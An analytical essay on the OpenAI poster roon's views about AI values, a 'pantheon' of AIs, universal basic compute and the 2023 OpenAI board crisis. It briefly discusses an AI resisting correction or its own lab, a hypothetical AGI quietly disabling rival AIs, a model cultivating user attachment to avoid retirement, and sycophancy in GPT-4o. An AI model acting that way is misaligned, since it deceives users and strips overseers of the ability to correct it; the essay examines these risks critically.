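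Roon told Askell that he had a low bar for what counts as worship, and admitted to jeremy that he was using poetic flourishes. But he still thought Anthropic was setting Claude up as "an ultimate arbiter of good", which he called a valid design choice. Jeremy's reply answers the charge of worship well but is a weaker answer to the loop, which depends on the jobs Anthropic gives Claude and would work the same way even if nobody there revered it. However, roon offered the hiring part as a guess, and he works for a competitor. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, found the description fairly accurate and Anthropic's relationship with Claude "pretty scary".

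The claim about GPT is weaker. Sasha Gusev replied that GPT had shown clear, reproducible preferences in a small experiment and was simply better at hiding them. Another user said that no model had made her feel more judged than GPT did when OpenAI introduced its guardrails. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI defended a narrower meaning, in which a tool may push back but refuses people only when the law or company policy requires it. He found it "a bit terrifying" that Claude may refuse Anthropic. The commenter antra answered that as AI systems make more complicated decisions, a company policy that covers all those decisions becomes indistinguishable from a set of values.

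Both designs carry a risk. If Claude can refuse Anthropic, it can resist a bad order, but it may also resist correction when its values are wrong. A model that never refuses is easier to correct, but whoever gives the orders can use its full power. Mowshowitz doubted that a powerful AI could remain a tool for long, because people turn tools into agents as soon as agents are more useful, as OpenAI had already done with its coding agent, Codex.

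### Does a pantheon keep humans in control?

Roon had worried about a single ruling AI since at least 2023, when he wrote "AGI Futures". In one outcome he imagined there, as *@tszzl (roon)* summarises it, a single superintelligence follows too narrow a set of values and keeps humanity in a comfortable prison, "an endless crib for an infinite baby". This AI might be doing exactly what its makers asked, so solving alignment in the narrow sense would not remove his worry. In May 2026 he reportedly wrote that it would be intolerable for any one group to control the ethical foundations of superintelligence.

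His alternative is a pantheon of many powerful AIs with different values. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 10% chance of having dangerously bad values. If one good AI can restrain the rest, the pantheon is very safe, because the chance that all five are bad is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if one bad AI can do irreparable harm, the pantheon is more dangerous than a single AI, because the chance that at least one of the five is bad is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single AI.

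The calculation also assumes that the AIs fail independently. According to *Persona Analysis*, roon called it worrying on 9 May 2026 that models seemed to have converged on similar beliefs about all important questions. This would not be surprising, since labs train on much the same text and copy one another's methods. Five models with the same blind spots give little more protection than one. Having labs try different approaches is still a sensible hedge while nobody knows which is right. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What is Anthropic?* was glad that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen different approaches.

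A pantheon might not last either. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AGI would have reason to disable its rivals before they became a threat, so quickly and quietly that people would see only unexplained failures. This argument is speculative and assumes that the attacker has a large enough advantage to win without provoking retaliation, which is less likely if several labs stay close in capability.

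Even a stable balance among AIs would not by itself leave people in charge, except perhaps the few who own the AIs. dw2 (2025), in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, argues that the small number of humans who control near-AGI systems deserve as much attention as the danger of misaligned AI. Rival companies can check one another and still leave everyone else without a say. GPT-4o's users, for example, could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they couldn't keep the model.

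The owners may lose control too. In the same thread roon mentioned "the whispering earring", from a Scott Alexander short story about an earring that always gives its wearer good advice. Its wearers live successful lives but gradually stop thinking for themselves. Someone who could choose among five such earrings would have the same problem. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people who defer to a capable AI do better than those who don't, so more and more people defer. Competition between labs could speed this up, since each lab wants people to consult its own model. In August 2025, users' attachment to GPT-4o made OpenAI reverse itself in about two days, without the model having to plan anything. A more capable model could cultivate that loyalty on purpose.

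Roon seems aware of this. According to *@tszzl (roon)*, in April 2026 he urged people to practise disagreeing with early AGIs before far more persuasive ones arrive. But this is a habit for individuals, and it gets harder to keep as the AI becomes right more often. His pantheon of AIs is a reasonable answer to the fear that one AI, or one lab's idea of goodness, will rule everyone, but it leaves open how people would overrule several AIs that are all wiser than they are.

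### Work and purpose after AGI

Roon's answer to what people would do in such a world is "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power. According to *Persona Analysis*, he predicted on 3 May 2026 that people would pool their "timeslices of superintelligence" to fight the great ideological battles of the future. He called this an outlet for *thymos*, a Greek word that political philosophers use for the desire to have one's worth recognised. A basic income would give people without jobs something to live on, but he also wanted them to have some power and something to struggle for.

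A week earlier he had posted that humans would stop using computers and "we can all go to the park". A popular reply pointed out that not everyone owns enough stock to stop working. *Persona Analysis* makes the same objection to universal basic compute, which it calls a political concept without an implementation. Roon did not say who would hand out the shares or pay for them. In April he had reportedly argued for taxing capital income, which could fund such a scheme, but he doesn't appear to have connected the two.

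Whether the idea would work depends on the missing details. If people can sell their shares, those who need rent money will sell, and the computing power will end up with the rich. If they can't sell, the shares will give them influence but no income. The size of the public portion matters too. If a government set aside 10% of all computing power and divided it equally, a movement that united half the population would control 5% of the total, while 90% stayed in private hands. And unless people could choose or modify the models that run on their share, they would be fighting those ideological battles with models whose characters a few companies had designed.

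## Speaking from inside OpenAI: crises, belief and style

Many people read roon because of where he works. In early 2024, when he told his followers that AGI would arrive whatever anyone did, he added that this should be "all the more clarifying coming from someone at OpenAI". An employee sees things that outsiders can't, but his colleagues, salary and loyalties can also influence what he wants to be true. Readers can rarely tell from a one-line post whether he is sharing what he knows or what he hopes.

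### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and put its mission, making AGI benefit all humanity, above any duty to investors. The board gave Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, one minute of warning, according to *OpenAI*, a timeline that Mowshowitz (thezvi) compiled over the weekend. By Monday Microsoft had promised jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. That day 505 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Wolfe (2023) put the count at 749 a day later in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*.

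Roon posted on 21 November that he, and probably many others, had learned that week about "the benevolence of Microsoft aligned via normal capital mechanisms", in contrast to "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions". Wolfe thought this was perhaps the best take on the affair. Roon was joking when he applied "aligned", a term about AI, to a corporation, but he was also making an argument. The profit motive had led Microsoft to offer the staff a refuge, while directors with a charitable mission had nearly wrecked OpenAI. That night the company agreed to bring Altman back under a new board.

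The board could dismiss a chief executive, but only the employees could empty the company by leaving, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made that easy. A commenter on Mowshowitz's timeline drew a gloomier lesson from the same events, that if a nonprofit lab tries to slow down, a giant company will offer to hire all its staff. On this reading, the "normal capital mechanisms" that roon praised also make it hard for any lab to slow down alone. By 2026, roon was asking governments to help with that problem.

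The post also did not settle whether the board had good reason to act. Mowshowitz thought at the time that the directors had botched the removal. He later concluded in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's conduct had merited it, partly because Altman had lied to board members about one another to force one of them out. He also wrote that the two sides fought largely over the public narrative. Roon's post commented on that fight and was a small part of it. It shows how one employee felt on 21 November, but the letter is better evidence of how the others felt.

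Investors and founders were saying that weekend that the affair would permanently discredit all concern about AI safety. A few months later, roon told Leahy that he had reminded people at the time not to "throw the baby out with the bath water", because alignment research was vital. Mowshowitz was glad of this, but alarmed that anyone had needed reminding. Roon's account is consistent with the November post, since someone can think a board is incompetent and still value the research it wanted to protect. But the account is his own and came later, and a reader would not have guessed it from the November post alone.

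### "In each case I was wrong to worry"

In the same reply to Leahy, preserved by thezvi, roon wrote that when a deployment worried him, he went to OpenAI's leadership to try to influence it. He added, "In each case I was wrong to worry." Outsiders seldom get testimony about how a lab handles dissent, though how much this account shows is an open question.

A worry can be justified even if the outcome is good. Suppose five releases each carried a 10% chance of serious harm. The chance that all five would pass without harm is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An employee who worried about each release would have judged the risk correctly every time, but would probably have seen no harm.

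Speaking up may also have changed the outcome. If leaders added a safeguard after hearing from roon, the uneventful release counts in favour of worrying. Mowshowitz read the remark roughly this way. He presumed that OpenAI had handled the problems and thought roon was right to raise them, since ideally most such concerns turn out fine. Leahy thought it was a bad sign that leadership could reassure roon so easily. Roon didn't say what the worries were or what leadership did about them, so it is unclear which reading is right.

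Some of his colleagues had a different experience. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. Fortune (2024) quotes him saying he had been disagreeing with leadership about "the company's core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He also wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure a couple of days earlier. The previous November, Leike had called on the board to resign, and Sutskever, after helping to remove Altman, had signed the letter demanding his return. So people could want Altman back and still be unhappy with how he ran the company.

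Leike was complaining about priorities and roon was talking about particular releases, so both accounts could be accurate. Gizmodo reports that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, saw more attention to practical risks, such as self-harm and bioweapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI that seeks power. That would help explain the difference, since a company like that might respond well to a worry about next week's launch and badly to one about superintelligence. Even on launches, OpenAI's record is mixed. Some of its own testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the company released it anyway.

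Asking current employees also gives a skewed picture if dissatisfied colleagues have left. Suppose 100 employees raise a concern, 20 get a poor answer, and those 20 resign. Anyone who then asks the remaining staff will hear only from the 80 who were satisfied. Roon is one of those who stayed. Farewell messages can also mislead, because people often want to leave on good terms. Six months after helping to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sutskever wrote in his departure message that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

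By August 2026, at least one person close to the company, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, had given up on raising concerns privately with leadership. He wrote that, as far as he knew, only about 20 people out of more than 1,000 were working on how to align and control AI that automates AI research. He said OpenAI had long discussed moving more people to this work, but that it would not happen unless enough researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet".

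### Faith, fate and "feeling the AGI"

People at OpenAI speak of "feeling the AGI", a phrase that Sutskever made popular there. Someone who feels the AGI expects it at a gut level, beyond accepting an argument that it is coming, and this expectation affects how they plan their life.

In an August 2026 post that thezvi quotes, Mo Bavarian, a longtime capabilities researcher at OpenAI, called the moment "surreal". He wrote that it felt like the eve of the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding. His reason was that models that could not reliably do grade-school maths a few years earlier were now solving problems at the highest level. As a result, he now thought nothing was more critical than alignment research, which he had once considered premature.

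Roon tends to express the same feeling in religious terms. In early 2024 he wrote that it was fine to watch "the dance of the gods, the clash of titans", but not to fret about the outcome. He told Leahy that constant existential worry usually comes from too little spirituality. On 7 March he wrote that persistent action requires faith, and that this is why "the greatest startups look like cults".

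Taken literally, the last of these is a fairly plausible claim about how people get difficult things done. Mowshowitz half accepted it, provided that people can give up the faith when it stops making sense. The talk of gods and titans is a metaphor that conveys the scale of what roon thinks is happening and makes an engineering job sound like a calling. It also makes the important events seem out of reach of the people watching.

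Roon had good reason to know that human decisions matter. The titans are companies, and in November 2023 he had watched four directors of one of them, OpenAI, remove its head on a video call and several hundred employees get the decision reversed within five days. About three months later he was telling people that nobody had any control. It is hard to credit a small board with "total destructive power" and also hold that human decisions make no difference. He could reply that the crisis changed who ran OpenAI but did little to change when AGI would arrive. That is a real argument, but it needs evidence about competitors and computing power, which talk of gods doesn't provide.

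Scott Alexander replied with the same imagery but used it to argue for resistance, which showed how little the imagery proves. He wrote that there is only one God, and that nothing amuses Him more than letting ordinary mortals "gum up" the plans of false demiurges, lesser beings who pose as the creator.

In the March thread, roon also wrote that people can honourably let "a trusted Other" define their duty, if the Other is braver and sees further than they do. Two years later he warned that Anthropic's staff revered Claude too much. The two views are consistent if he thinks the Other must be human. That would be a sensible condition, but he did not state it in 2024.

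*roon (@tszzl) — Persona Analysis*, a profile based on about 100 of his posts and 60 replies, mostly from spring 2026, offers a kinder account of the vocabulary. It says he was using words like monasteries and pantheons because "product-marketing English has run out". The wording is the profile's, but it fits how roon writes. Words like "feature" and "user" don't help describe a friend who won't ask Claude an embarrassing question for fear of being judged. But Bavarian and Shavit wrote about the same events in ordinary English, without marketing or religious language.

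In August 2026 roon called it false modesty to dismiss the singularity's importance. A user named Anton51 replied that he sounded like a religious fanatic and that the singularity was a myth. "I am a religious fanatic, thank you for noticing", roon answered. It is a good joke that defuses the insult by accepting it, but roon didn't address the claim that the singularity was a myth. Sounding religious doesn't make a forecast wrong, so he had no need to concede anything. Mowshowitz, quoting the exchange, responded to the claim by pointing to how fast AI had been advancing in mathematics and other fields.

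### Vague posts and deleted posts

OpenAI staff are known for vagueposting, which means posting cryptic hints that followers study for clues about unreleased models. In August 2026 an employee who posts as Tibo wrote that there would be signs on the day "we develop really good models", such as sudden efficiency gains and things getting faster. Altman posted, "it could be faster." Mowshowitz took "really good models" as code for AI that starts to automate AI research. About a day later OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. Around the same time it locked down an unreleased model, Astra, as a precaution, though Altman still intended to release it soon.

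In hindsight the posts look like hints, but they might have referred to Astra, the mathematics, or nothing in particular. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was already reporting efficiency gains of this kind for two other models. Announcements also come so often that one will follow almost any post. If a lab announces something notable every three weeks, about a third of posts made on random days will fall within the week before an announcement.

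Shortly before the board removed him in 2023, Altman said he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back". Some people guessed that a secret breakthrough had led to the firing, but Mowshowitz found no concrete evidence for this. Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as interim chief executive, said he had checked and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety.

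Roon joked about this in early 2024: "people will always think my vague tweets are about agi but they're about love". Some of them probably are about love, but an employee who had hinted at something real and wanted to be able to deny it would write the same thing, so readers can't tell from the joke what the tweets are about.

Around the same time, roon explained that he deletes posts when the "miscommunication risk is high", and he called people who take screenshots antisocial. This is a fair reason for someone with hundreds of thousands of followers, many of whom treat his posts as leaks from OpenAI. But deletion also makes misunderstandings harder to correct. For example, Tolga Bilge wrote that he broadly agreed with roon about OpenAI's lack of control, but roon had since deleted the post Bilge was responding to, so readers have only Bilge's paraphrase of it. Mowshowitz said that his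 long write-up of the episode was largely an attempt to preserve the discussion.

The posts matter more because roon works at OpenAI. When French-Owen left the company, he published "Reflections on OpenAI", an essay comparing its beginnings to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Willison (2025) highlighted that passage, which resembles roon's earlier comparison with Oppenheimer. French-Owen described a secretive firm that had grown from 1,000 people to 3,000 in about a year and whose staff communicated through Slack instead of email. He also said that if a post about OpenAI went viral, someone there would probably read it and take it into account. According to TechSpot, a friend of his joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes".

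Altman pays attention to those vibes too. *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026) quotes a memo in which he warned employees that he expected the vibes "to be rough for a bit". So roon's colleagues are part of his audience, and a post that seems addressed to the public may also be an attempt to influence them. He posts on X, which is owned by Elon Musk, with whom Altman has had several legal fights.

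### Aphorism as argument

Much of the case for roon's style is that he says things in public that most lab employees keep to themselves. In 2024 he admitted that some deployments had worried him, told critics when they had made a good point, and argued with people who thought his work might kill everyone. Such openness was rare at a company as secretive as the OpenAI French-Owen describes.

Such candour had become less rare by 2026, and some of it was more precise than roon's remark that living through the singularity "bodes poorly in some ways". After signing the statement on pacing, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote under his own name that he saw something like a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. He put another 30% on a future that falls far short of what a wiser civilisation could have had. He called these numbers very approximate and said they changed from day to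 day.

Mowshowitz regularly works through the arguments that roon's short, provocative posts start. He quotes a post and its replies, then says which parts he accepts and which he doesn't. He has called roon one of the few candidates for "a Worthy Opponent" on AI risk, someone whose arguments for pressing ahead are "some good, some bad and many absurd".

In 2024 he did this with roon's posts about having no control over AGI, keeping the advice about idle worry and rejecting the fatalism. A few dozen words from roon led to a useful discussion, though other people did most of the careful work in it. Readers who know roon mainly through the newsletter mostly see posts selected by someone who disagrees with him on many points.

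The drawback is that a claim in this form can turn into a joke when someone challenges it. Roon told a large audience that Leahy had "kinda cooked my ass", and then answered "Yes" when Christian Keil called Leahy's argument a near miss. Readers who took the first remark as a real concession look humourless, though roon may have partly meant it. Either way, being wrong does him little harm. By contrast, if Shavit's figure of 20 people in 1,000 were false, OpenAI could show it.

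Readers also can't easily tell roon's private opinion from his employer's interest. In a post on 21 November 2023, he praised OpenAI's main partner while the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. He may well have believed what he wrote. Wolfe, who admired the post, told her readers that her husband worked at OpenAI and had signed the letter. Roon's readers know who employs him, but the pseudonym hides how senior he is and how much money he had at stake.

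Using a real name solves only part of this. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI but writes under his own name, argued in August 2026 that with "even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". That is a convenient belief for a company that sells AI. Mowshowitz didn't bring this up and criticized Ball's reasoning instead. He thought Ball was underestimating what superintelligence would be like, and that if so, moderate prudence would not be enough. This seems the right way to treat an argument, since anyone can examine its premises whatever the author's motives. But a statement like roon's "In each case I was wrong to worry" gives no premises to examine, so readers have to take his word for it, and they know too little about his position to give it much weight.
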